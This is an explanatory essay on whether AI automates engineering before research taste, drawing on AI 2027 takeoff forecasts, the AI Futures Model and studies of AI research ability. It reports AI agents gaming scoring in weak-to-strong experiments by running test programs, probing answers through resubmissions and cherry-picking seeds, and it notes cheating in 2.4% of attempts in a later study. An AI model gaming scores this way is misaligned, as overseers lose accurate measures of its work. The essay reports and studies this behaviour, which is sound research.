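# Whether AI will automate engineering before research taste, and what that means for AI safety work

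## Engineering, research taste, and why engineering might be automated first

AI research and development means building more capable AI systems by finding better ways to train them, better data to train them on, and better ways to use the trained systems. AI systems now do a growing share of this work, and they write most of the code at the leading companies. Forecasters follow the trend because an AI that could do all of the work would speed up its own improvement. AI safety researchers, who try to make AI systems safe and faithful to what people intend, also want to know which of their skills will stay scarce, since their research consists of much the same tasks.

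People often divide research work into engineering and research taste. *Engineering* means writing code and setting up, running and monitoring experiments. *Research taste* means skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and drawing the right lessons from their results. Several influential forecasts assume that AI will master engineering first. In *Takeoff Forecast*, a companion to the AI Futures Project's scenario AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) make the same division but call the two parts experiment implementation and experiment selection. They picture a period in which elite human scientists direct large teams of AI agents (systems that work through long tasks on their own) to carry out the scientists' ideas.

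### One cycle of research

Suppose a team finds that its small language model is bad at arithmetic. Someone suspects the cause is the tokenizer, the software that splits text into pieces before the model reads it, because it splits long numbers at odd places.

| Step | What the team does | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a question | Decides that arithmetic deserves a month, and that the chopping of numbers is the suspect to pursue | Taste |
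| Design an experiment | Plans to train two small models on the same text, one of which reads numbers digit by digit | Taste |
| Code it | Writes the new chopping software and adapts the training program | Engineering |
| Run it | Starts both training runs, watches for crashes, restarts what fails | Engineering |
| Interpret it | Judges whether a small gain is real, and whether it would survive in a larger model | Taste |
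| Choose again | Scales the idea up, turns to another suspect, or drops arithmetic | Taste |

AI researchers spend most of their hours on engineering. Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, spoke to eight researchers, and all of them described coding and debugging as slow work that stayed central even as they became more senior. Forming hypotheses and planning, which depend on research taste, seemed to take them little time by comparison. But a bad choice at that stage wastes all the hours spent carrying it out.

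"Engineering" and "research taste" are coarse labels for the work of AI research. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks the research cycle into more than sixty tasks, and it divides the tasks that call for taste especially finely because people disagree about them. Kokotajlo and Lifland concede that the real process is fractal. The coding step, for example, contains a smaller loop in which an engineer thinks of a feature, drafts it, runs it and looks at the result, which also takes small judgements. The table therefore marks where each kind of work dominates.

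### What taste is not

Knowledge of a field is easy to mistake for research taste. In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), the AI researcher Chris Olah treats theoretical knowledge as a prerequisite for taste, and he warns that people who try to pick the perfect problem before doing hands-on work tend to fail. But knowledge alone doesn't tell a researcher which problem to choose. Today's language models have been trained on more papers than any person could read, and if that were enough to produce taste, whether AI can acquire it would no longer be an open question.

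AI has also become better at optimising towards a goal that somebody else sets. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from its Anthropic Institute, describes a test in which the company's model Claude has to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Between May 2025 and April 2026, the average speedup rose from about 3 times to about 52 times. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times. Claude chooses what to try next, which takes some judgement, but Anthropic set the goal and provided the way to measure speed, and a poor attempt does little harm.

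Deciding what to measure is a large part of research taste, and a researcher doesn't have to do it when a task comes with a score. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of skill at designing and interpreting experiments, hid the scoring rule from two models on four problems, so they had to devise their own metrics. By the paper's measure, both models did roughly half as well as when they could see the rule, though with so few problems the drop could be chance. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly made its metric from part of its own training data, and that metric often predicted the true score poorly.

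Research taste differs from skill at judging finished work, because a researcher has to choose a direction before knowing how the experiments will come out, whereas someone ranking published papers already knows. Judging untested proposals well is also only part of research taste. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, distinguishes evaluating a proposed direction from generating candidate directions, which includes noticing when an old question is no longer worth answering. An AI could grade every proposal it receives correctly and still spend a year on a problem it should have dropped.

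The definitions are harder to apply to a surprising result, because what researchers call debugging involves both skills. Suppose the model that reads numbers digit by digit turns out twice as good at arithmetic as anyone expected. A result that good is often a mistake; perhaps the test questions leaked into the training text. Searching the text for them is engineering, and the search has a definite answer. Suspecting a leak, deciding that the search is worth a day, and deciding what to believe if it finds nothing are all matters of taste.

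Disappointing results raise the same problem. One of Owen's interviewees imagined asking an AI agent to try a method from a paper, hearing that it had failed, and not knowing whether the method was bad or the agent had made a mistake. Bad engineering makes the evidence researchers use to judge ideas less reliable. Repeating a run guards against one version of this problem by showing how much the score varies by chance. In the attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human researchers measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than it. Claude Fable 5.1, one of the best models Jaffe and Sherburn tested, rarely repeated a run. Repeating a run takes almost no engineering, but it is hard to recognize when a result needs it.

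Jaffe and Sherburn's set-up suggests that research taste and engineering can be studied separately, even though the line between them is blurry. The model being tested only describes experiments and reads reports, while a second AI, the same one for every model tested, writes and runs the code. When they let a single model do both jobs, it performed about as well as it had when the jobs were split. Their problems were small and had clear scores, so splitting the jobs may hurt performance more in messier research.

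### The argument that engineering goes first

Developers train AI systems by having them attempt enormous numbers of tasks and reinforcing the attempts that score well. The argument is that these systems should therefore learn a skill early if attempts at it are easy to score and examples are plentiful.

Code fits this description. A computer can run a program against a set of tests and report within seconds whether it passes, with no person involved. Chen and colleagues rank formal proof checkers highest among the signals that AI systems can learn from, followed by tests and other feedback from running code, then AI judges, and finally a model's own confidence. Across the papers they surveyed, AI systems improved themselves most where the signal was most reliable. Chen and colleagues put research taste among the tasks that have no dependable check. Kokotajlo and Lifland contrast asking whether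 code passes all its tests with asking whether research contributes substantially to the field.

Tests also fail to measure much of what makes engineering good. Kokotajlo and Lifland themselves give the example of secure, clean code that faithfully captures what the scientist in charge had in mind, which no test suite scores. Anthropic likewise counts code as good only if another engineer can understand it and build on it. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly level by mid-2026. Those are impressions, and staff did not all agree, but if they are even approximately right, AI has learned a good deal of engineering that nobody could score cleanly. Missing scores would then slow learning without stopping it, and the same could be true of taste. This is the strongest objection to the argument because the argument depends so heavily on scoring.

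Another reason to expect engineering to be automated first is that it has more training data. A great deal of code already exists, and developers can create more practice problems because they can check the answers. Research decisions are less well documented, since researchers mostly publish what worked and seldom describe the ideas they considered and dropped.

Thin data matters less if skills carry over from engineering to research. A great engineer and a great scientist may share the same habits, such as making plans and noticing when they are stuck, and differ mainly in what they know. Kokotajlo and Lifland take this possibility seriously, giving a 15% chance that the first AI to match the best coders would also match or nearly match the best researchers. Jaffe and Sherburn offer some indirect support. The research taste they measure has been rising, and they suspect the rise may be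 a by-product of general progress, since the leading companies may not yet be training for taste directly.

Feedback is also slower in research than in engineering. Olah points out that a proper test of a research idea often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback a year. Feedback on a coding task takes minutes. Research results are harder to interpret too, because a project can fail even though it was a sensible bet, or succeed by luck.

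People get round this with substitutes. Olah advises young researchers to list ideas and have a mentor rate each from 1 to 10, which gives noisier feedback but far more of it. Similar substitutes work for AI, up to a point. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a model that learned from citations to predict which papers would have more impact, and it still predicted well for later years and unfamiliar fields. The system in *TIGER* (2026) learns from one researcher's own ratings of ideas. So the claim that nobody can score taste is too strong, but these scores measure something narrower than taste. Citations reflect what a community took up and ratings reflect what one person likes, so an idea can score well on either even if the experiment would fail. Chen and colleagues also cite a known hazard of learned scores: if a system is optimised hard enough for one, true quality peaks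 and then falls. The results of *IdeaTaste* (2026) fit this worry. Experts compared AI proposals with human papers without knowing which was which, and the proposals trailed furthest on expected success.

Another reply is that automated engineering will itself supply the missing experience, because an AI researcher that spends no time coding can run more experiments a year and learn from each. This is partly right, but the gain is modest. If an idea takes four months to test and half of that is coding, automating the coding cuts the test to two months, so the researcher gets six results a year instead of three. Running many copies of the AI in parallel would add more, but all the copies share the same *experiment compute*, the computing power a research group has for running experiments. Small experiments are less constrained by this limit than large ones, so AI will probably get good at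 designing quick tests well before it gets good at choosing a year's research agenda. Automation would then extend gradually from engineering into research taste.

Anthropic raises the broadest doubt, suggesting that research taste might be one more ability that AI systems lack for a time and then acquire, as happened with explaining why a joke is funny. This is compatible with every premise above, since the premises suggest that engineering will be automated first but provide very little evidence about how long the gap will last. The joke precedent is weaker than it looks, because ordinary text contains many explanations of jokes and far fewer records of researchers choosing between experiments. Anthropic calls it "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods could produce the missing judgement.

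So far, AI has automated engineering ahead of research taste. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, while the company still counted choosing problems, knowing which results to trust and recognising dead ends as human strengths. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI announced that it had met its September 2026 goal of an automated research intern, which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, and it wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. These targets imply a gap of eighteen months, though they are not forecasts.

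### Why the part left over sets the pace

Suppose AI automates only the coding in a research project that used to take 100 days, 50 of them spent coding. If AI codes 100 times faster, the coding takes half a day and the other work still takes 50 days. The project then takes 50.5 days, which is about 1.98 times faster than before, and even infinitely fast coding would only make it twice as fast.

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. The share *p* matters far more than the speedup *s*. If coding had taken 80 of the 100 days, the same hundredfold gain would have made the project about 4.8 times as fast. Anthropic ran into a version of this problem when Claude was writing so much of its code that human review became a bottleneck.

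This calculation assumes that the work stays organized the same way, but a sensible laboratory would reorganize it. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who also suppose that coding becomes about 100 times faster, expect companies to lend one team most of the chips for a while, since that team no longer leaves them idle while it codes. They also expect smaller experiments and fewer runs lost to bugs. These changes would shorten the other 50 days, but they still expect the overall speedup to be far less than 100-fold.

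Researchers may spend much of those 50 days waiting for experiments to finish, where the limit is experiment compute, rather than exercising taste. Taste still matters here because it affects how many experiments a project needs. Jaffe and Sherburn base their measure on this idea, counting a researcher who matches an expert's result with half the computing time as having twice the expert's taste. If 40 of the remaining 50 days are waiting, a researcher with twice the taste saves 20 of them and the project finishes in 30.5 days, about 3.3 times as fast as at the start. Making the coding another hundred times faster would save less than half a day.

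## How the AI Futures Project puts research taste into its forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, first estimated how long research taste would stay scarce after AI takes over engineering in April 2025, in the takeoff forecast behind AI 2027. "Takeoff" means the period between full automation of coding and AI far beyond human ability, which Kokotajlo and Lifland divide into milestones. Their forecast starts in March 2027, when AI fully automates coding in the scenario, and assumes that computing power for training does not increase after that.

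### From superhuman coder to Superhuman AI Researcher

A *superhuman coder* does the coding tasks of AI research as well as an AI company's best engineer and 30 times faster. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers, using 5% of its computing power. A *Superhuman AI Researcher* meets the same conditions for all of AI research, including choosing experiments and interpreting the results, so the research no longer needs people.

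Kokotajlo and Lifland consider four possibilities for what the coder would still lack.

| What the superhuman coder lacks | Odds | Time to fix it with people alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or very little | 15% | None |
| Training environments that teach research skills | 25% | About 2 years |
| Such environments, and much more computing power to train in them | 30% | About 5 years |
| A scientific advance, because existing methods cannot teach the skills | 30% | About 5 years |

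A training environment is a set of practice tasks with some way of scoring attempts. For research taste, Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest having an AI predict an experiment's result before it runs, or having a model whose training data stops six months ago pick the most promising breakthroughs since then. Such tasks partly solve the problem of scoring taste, but they would not help if the obstacle were scientific. For example, a research scientist may have to learn from very few examples in a way that an engineer does not, and current training methods may be bad at that. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that such an obstacle would take years, but not decades, to overcome, judging by how many similar obstacles researchers overcame in the past decade.

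If there is a gap at all, Kokotajlo and Lifland's central estimate is that people would need 4 years to close it without the superhuman coder's help, with an 80% interval of 1.5 to 10 years. They estimate that the superhuman coder makes AI software improve 5 times as fast, and that a Superhuman AI Researcher would make it improve 25 times as fast. Four years of work would take just under ten months at a steady 5 times the speed, and about two months at a steady 25 times. The speedup rises from 5 to 25 times during this step, and their simulation gives a median of 0.3 years, or a bit under four months, for how long taste alone would stay scarce in the original forecast. There is a one in ten chance that it lasts more than about 11 months. Four professional forecasters from FutureSearch gave a longer median of 0.55 years.

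The superhuman coder also has some research taste from the start. In their median case, Kokotajlo and Lifland place its taste at the 25th percentile of researchers at the leading company, while elsewhere the project assumes at least the 50th. At either level, it would choose experiments better than some of the company's own researchers. The judgement of the better researchers stays scarce for those four months.

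### Where the 5 and the 25 come from

Both figures are *progress multipliers*, which measure how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than with people alone. For the superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the speedup from each change they expect nearly instant coding to bring. Lending chips to one team at a time gives a speedup of 1.5 to 3 times, smaller experiments give 1.2 to 2, less waste gives 1.2 to 2, and more elaborate experiments give 1.1 to 1.5. They then multiply by 0.8 to 1 because copies of the coder share blind spots. The combined estimate is 5.8, which they lower to 5.

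They lowered it partly because the same method gave a multiplier of 417 for the Superhuman AI Researcher, which they found too high to believe. So for that milestone they relied mainly on surveys and a thought experiment.

If everyone at the company worked 30 times faster but the company had no more chips, each person would have a thirtieth of the experiment compute for each hour they work. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median guess was that they would work at 60% of their usual speed with a tenth of their usual compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% because research at the leading companies depends more on compute, then extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth of the compute. Working 30 times faster at 22% efficiency produces about 7 times the progress.

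The other adjustments start from that 7. Having 30 times as many workers multiplies progress by about 3, since extra workers can watch runs and think harder about each design but cannot create more chips. Raising everyone to the level of the best researcher multiplies it by another 2.5, which brings the total to 52.5. Near-identical copies lack the variety of a human staff, which reduces the speed by between 5% and 75%, and the final figure is 26. A separate survey of five current or former employees of leading AI companies about a similar scenario gave 24 after adjustments. Kokotajlo and Lifland settled on 25.

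The factor of 2.5 comes from the AI Futures Project's own survey. The project's forecasters asked friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. The median of the eight answers was 6.25 times, or 3.25 times for experiment selection alone. A real company already employs some top researchers, so the forecasters credit the AI with half of the 6.25-fold gain in multiplicative terms, which is the square root of 6.25, or 2.5.

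Eight friends is a very small sample, but their answers affect the result only modestly. Before seeing them, the authors had guessed 4x, which would cut the skill factor from 2.5 to 2 and the multiplier from 26 to about 21. The penalty for lack of diversity matters more, since its range spans nearly a factor of four and the authors call it a wild guess.

The 3.25 matters more later in the forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland define a superintelligent AI researcher as one whose lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median. They count that as two more factors of 3.25, a roughly tenfold speedup that raises the multiplier from 25 to 250. By then all the engineering is automated, and better taste is the main source of further speedup.

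### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the project replaced this forecast with a three-stage simulation called the AI Futures Model. The first stage ends with the *Automated Coder*, an AI that can replace a leading company's whole coding staff. This milestone is somewhat easier than the superhuman coder because its efficiency requirement is weaker. The second stage covers the automation of research taste and ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher. In the third, AI improves itself without human researchers.

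Engineering and taste enter the simulation separately. Coding labour and experiment compute determine how many experiments the company can run, and taste multiplies what it gets out of each one. Extra coding labour matters less as the company runs short of chips.

The simulation ties an AI's taste to its *effective compute*, the computing power that developers would need to train an equally capable model with today's methods. Effective compute grows when companies use more chips or find better training methods. Each tenfold increase raises the AI's taste by a fixed number of standard deviations on the scale of human researchers.

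Those standard deviations then become a multiplier. A researcher about 3 standard deviations above the median, roughly the best in a thousand, gets 3.7 times as much out of each experiment as the median researcher. The simulation continues the same curve for AI, so that

taste = 3.7^(*s*/3)

where *s* is the number of standard deviations above the median. At 6 this gives about 14, and at 9 about 50. The model also contains an upper limit on taste, which bends the curve downward eventually. No human has ever been 9 standard deviations above the median, so nobody can check whether such a researcher would be 50 times as good at picking experiments.

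Better taste can feed on itself. It produces better software, which raises effective compute, which raises taste again. At the same time, new improvements get harder to find. The project calls the case where taste wins this race a *taste-only singularity*, meaning that progress would keep speeding up from better taste alone, with no additional chips or coding. Let *m* be the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles, and let *β* measure how quickly improvements get harder to find. Each doubling of research speed then takes

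*b* = 2^(*β*/*m* − 1)

times as long as the doubling before it.

Suppose the first doubling takes a year. If *b* is 0.7, the next takes 0.7 years, the one after that 0.49, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3 years. In practice some limit would intervene, but research would first become enormously faster. If *b* is 1.2, the doublings take 1 year, 1.2 years, 1.44 years and so on, and the total grows without limit. Ten doublings, which make research about a thousand times faster, would take 26 years if *b* is 1.2 and a little over three if it is 0.7.

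AI 2027's takeoff forecast implied a *b* of about 0.7. The new model's median is 1.2 with Lifland's settings, and at that value taste alone does not cause a runaway. But successive doublings get faster in 38% of the simulated runs, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in AI 2027. These figures leave out the growing supply of chips, which makes takeoff faster than taste alone would.

The time between the milestones also grew. In December 2025, Kokotajlo adjusted the model's output using his own judgement and gave median forecasts of 2030 for the Automated Coder and 2031 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Research taste would then be the only skill still scarce for about a year, around three times as long as in AI 2027.

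### How much depends on guesses

The speed of takeoff depends heavily on what the project calls the taste slope, the rate at which research taste rises with effective compute. In December 2025 there was hardly any direct evidence about the slope, so the forecasters looked at how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other skills and assumed that taste would behave similarly. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) drew on a forthcoming test of research taste by P-Zero Research. Lifland raised his median slope from 2.1 to 2.3, and his estimate of the best researchers' advantage over the median researcher from 3.7 times to 4 times. Halstead's slope was 2.69 and Kokotajlo's was already 3.

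These seemingly small differences are enough to separate a slowdown from a runaway acceleration. Lifland's December settings make *β* about 1.27 times *m*, which gives a *b* of about 1.2. Since *m* rises in proportion to the slope, replacing his slope of 2.1 with Kokotajlo's 3 and keeping everything else fixed lowers *b* to about 0.93, so each doubling would be faster than the last. Whether taste alone can sustain an acceleration therefore depends on the slope, which the forecasters mostly have to guess.

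Taste also might not follow effective compute very closely. If AI has to learn taste from its own experiments, what it learns will go out of date as the field moves to larger models and new methods, and the second stage could take longer than it does in the simulation.

Thomas Kwa, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, questions whether a forecast needs research taste at all. His February 2026 model, described in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. He objects that the larger model's forecast for the Automated Coder can move from 2028 to 2049 depending on a single setting, which governs how fast AI becomes able to handle longer coding tasks. His model tracks only the share of AI research that AI can do. It treats early taste as part of the planning that goes into coding and leaves out taste beyond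 the human level.

Kwa's median run reaches 99% automation in late 2032. His model uses one curve for both coding and taste, so it can't show a gap between when AI automates each. Even so, most of his runs have research output growing by a factor of 300 to 3,000 by 2035, though he assumes that AI never automates the work completely. He accepts that superhuman taste could make takeoff faster than his model predicts. So modeling taste separately matters less for forecasting whether AI transforms its own development by the mid-2030s than for forecasting how long people keep a useful role near the end.

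### The 2026 updates

For much of 2026 the project's forecasts changed gradually. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% of the scenario's pace, which Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised to 75%. At 65%, the four-month gap between coder and researcher would become five to six months. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The reasons it gave were all about coding, such as the impressive performance of Claude Opus 4.6.

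*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that by August, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029, and Lifland's was January 2030. Kokotajlo also gave even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, a little over a year after his Automated Coder median. The update made fast takeoffs less likely by adding a delay that the simulation had left out. When researchers discover a better training method, they still have to train a new model before they benefit from it.

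The large change came in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on unusual access to the company's internal data, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converted this into a 1.7-fold speedup caused by AI, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Even Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

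Everyone who wrote the November update now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Extending the recent trend in research taste in a straight line gives a date between July and September 2027. Extending the speedups reported by AI company staff gives mid-2028. The earliest date, February 2027, comes from keeping only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match a 1.7-fold speedup. In the median of those runs, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026.

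The November forecast leaves little time for research taste to be scarce. If AI companies still needed their software engineers when the update appeared on 10 November, they would have less than fourteen months to finish automating coding and automate taste to reach a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027. On the February date, both would happen in about three months.

The evidence for this forecast is uneven. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the data comes from tasks with clear answers, and these tasks call for the least taste. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind the 80%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly,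 There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

A doubling in the pace of overall progress implies a much larger speedup in researchers' work. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons that software must be improving 2 to 3 times as fast, because it is only one source of progress, alongside more training compute. Finding software improvements takes both labour and experiment compute. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the software speedup, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra then raises the estimate to about 10 because the easiest improvements have already been found. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

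Faster engineering could account for most of this acceleration. Kokotajlo and Lifland originally expected a superhuman coder with below-average taste to make software improve 5 times as fast, well above Cotra's 2 to 3 times, so the acceleration does not show that AI has learned to choose experiments well. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. That would be evidence against a shortage of taste, but Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

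## How good AI systems are at research judgement so far

Researchers have only recently begun to test research judgement directly, and their tests differ mainly in how much people decide before the AI starts. The table starts with tests where people decide nearly everything and ends with those where they decide much less.

| What the AI does | Who chooses the problem | What decides success |
|---|---|---|
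| Speeds up existing training code | Anthropic | Measured speed |
| Finds a training method that raises a score | Researchers | Benchmarks that the researchers picked |
| Chooses experiments on a fixed problem | The test's designers | A score that the designers wrote |
| Suggests the next step in a research session | An Anthropic researcher | Another AI, which knows how the session ended |
| Proposes experiments after reading a paper | The AI | Three AI auditors |
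| Picks the better of two research proposals | An AI, using questions drawn from people's projects | The preferences of experienced researchers |

### Carrying out work that people specify

The evidence of AI ability is strongest for execution. Claude writes most of the code that Anthropic merges, but Anthropic's staff choose the projects. Anthropic also set the goal when it tested how much Claude could speed up existing code. Claude reached a 52-fold speedup, but Anthropic warns against reading much into that figure, which depends on how inefficient the starting code was. Claude's improvement over earlier Claude models and its lead over a skilled person working on the same code are more informative.

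Claude has also improved at engineering problems that nobody has specified clearly. In May 2026 it succeeded in 76% of coding sessions on the most open-ended problems, up 50 percentage points in six months, though another copy of Claude judged whether each session succeeded. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and very little explanation. Claude tried one setting at a time, found the debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic would have expected this to take two to three days.

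OpenAI describes a similar change, with its agents producing more than three days of research output for each day of human research (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). This figure measures volume, and a laboratory could triple its output without choosing better experiments.

### Research towards a given score

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the open AI safety problem of how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one. The weak teacher stands in for people who have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. A method scores 0 if the strong model is no better than its teacher after training, and 1 if it does as well as it would have after training on correct answers.

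Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23% of this gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, or 800 hours in total, and recovered 97% for about $18,000. The agents devised the methods and designed every experiment. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), calls the problem "unusually well-suited to automation" because it has a single objective score.

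People also gave each agent a vague starting direction, such as looking inside the model or reweighting the training data. These directions take little effort to write, but without them the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. Even then, they scored almost three times as high as the people had.

The agents' best method worked on other kinds of data, recovering 94% of the gap in maths and 47% in coding. Their second-best worked in maths but made the coding results worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, it gained half a point, which is within the noise. They tested only one method and suspect they set it up poorly, so this failure is weak evidence. But they think the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data the agents were given.

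The agents also exploited the scoring. In maths, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. In coding, where the task was to predict whether a program was correct, agents simply ran the programs. Some changed one prediction at a time and resubmitted, working out the correct answer from the change in score. Others trained with many random seeds and kept the result that happened to score best. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Research taste includes recognising when a high score is meaningless, and people had to do that here.

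Wen and colleagues nonetheless question how much taste matters. Many of the directions that worked were ones they had expected to fail, and if each experiment takes little enough time and compute, agents might find by brute force what a researcher with excellent taste would have picked. That is plausible for this problem, where a training run took less than two hours, but much less so for the decisions where good taste matters most, when each attempt takes weeks and a large share of a company's chips.

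In a second, broader experiment in August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, 2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known failures, including deception, leaking private information and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each failure, five agents proposed training methods, tried them on a small model for about half an hour at a time, and saw the scores on three to five benchmarks. They found methods that helped with each failure. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

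On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, averaged over several runs, while proposals from six experienced safety researchers closed 20% on average. The comparison favours the agents, which tried about 150 methods per failure and kept the best. The 28 researchers in the whole study had up to eight hours to write down a method and could not revise it after seeing a result. Anthropic accepts that this is not a direct comparison. It also reports that Claude's best method for deception did 20% better than the best human proposal, a much smaller lead than the averages suggest.

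The August study contains a better test of whether the agents needed human taste. Chen, Wen and Kirchner started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well, so expert advice about where to begin had no measurable benefit on these problems. But people had already chosen the failures and the benchmarks, and when the agents worked towards a single benchmark instead of several, their gains did not generalise.

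Chen, Wen and Kirchner also found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. They limit their claims to failures that somebody can already measure. A new or rare failure has no benchmark, so the agents would have no score to improve. They did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further training, and researchers at the leading companies might have set a higher human baseline.

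The August methods worked better on a production model than the April methods had. Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model, and closed 65% of the safety gap. Anthropic's released version of Opus 4.8, which went through full alignment training, closes 72%.

### Choosing experiments within a fixed problem

Agents that can try 150 methods can succeed despite many bad ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn leave less room for bad ideas by giving models and people the same 40 hours on a single chip. They wrote eight problems, recruited 24 experts and took the best human attempt at each problem as the baseline. In October 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 beat that baseline, reaching comparable scores with 2.3 times less computing time, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The 95% interval for the computing-time ratio is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there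 are only eight problems and results vary greatly between them.

Since December 2025, the models' advantage in computing time has doubled every three months, compared with every fourteen months before. The quality of their final results, regardless of how long they took, has doubled about every fifteen months throughout. Models are therefore getting much faster at reaching an expert's result, but their ability to improve on it is growing no faster than before.

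None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the literature. The experts' submissions contained nothing new either. Most of the stronger model submissions combined published techniques. Careful recombination is probably a good strategy for both models and experts when they have forty hours to work on a problem with a clear score.

### Choosing the next step

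Anthropic's next-step test uses real research sessions, which are messier. In sessions from early 2026, the company found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. It showed various Claude models the work up to each of these moments and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It preferred the suggestion of Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51% of the time. By April 2026, the figure for Mythos Preview was 64%.

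The choice of moments favours the models, because the researcher had made a poor decision in every one, so almost any sensible alternative had a good chance of looking better. When Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher had made a strong decision, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

The two results suggest that the researchers were still ahead. A model that wins 64% of comparisons at weak moments and 20% at strong ones would win fewer than half overall if more than about 32% of the moments were strong. Anthropic's researchers presumably make good decisions more often than that. This calculation is rough, since the best model may win more than 20% of comparisons at strong moments. The judge also never saw the results of following a model's suggestion. The rise from 51% to 64% is more reliable than either figure, because every model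 was tested on the same moments.

### Deciding what to study

Models do less well when they have to come up with the question. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six models seven recent papers on language processing and asked for small experiments that might open a direction worth pursuing. A separate AI tried to run all 415 proposed experiments. AI judges rated 194 of them sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a way most researchers would not have thought of. About two thirds of the experiments built on the original paper, and only 5% opened a new direction.

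The models were also poor at choosing among their own ideas. Their first choice matched the auditors' favourite 38% of the time, against 20% for a random pick from five, but always taking the experiment the model had written down first did about as well. Kanke had no human researchers do the same task, so the study doesn't establish whether people would choose better.

*IdeaTaste* compares models with people more directly. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals based on the literature up to 2025, and the researchers compared these with papers published in the same fields in 2026. The proposals covered similar tasks and methods, but rarely matched the concrete approaches that people pursued. Expert reviewers found little sign that the proposals differed because they contained something the field had missed, and they gave the lowest ratings to proposals that resembled no human paper.

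### TASTE and the trouble with expert opinion

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart and felt strongly confident.

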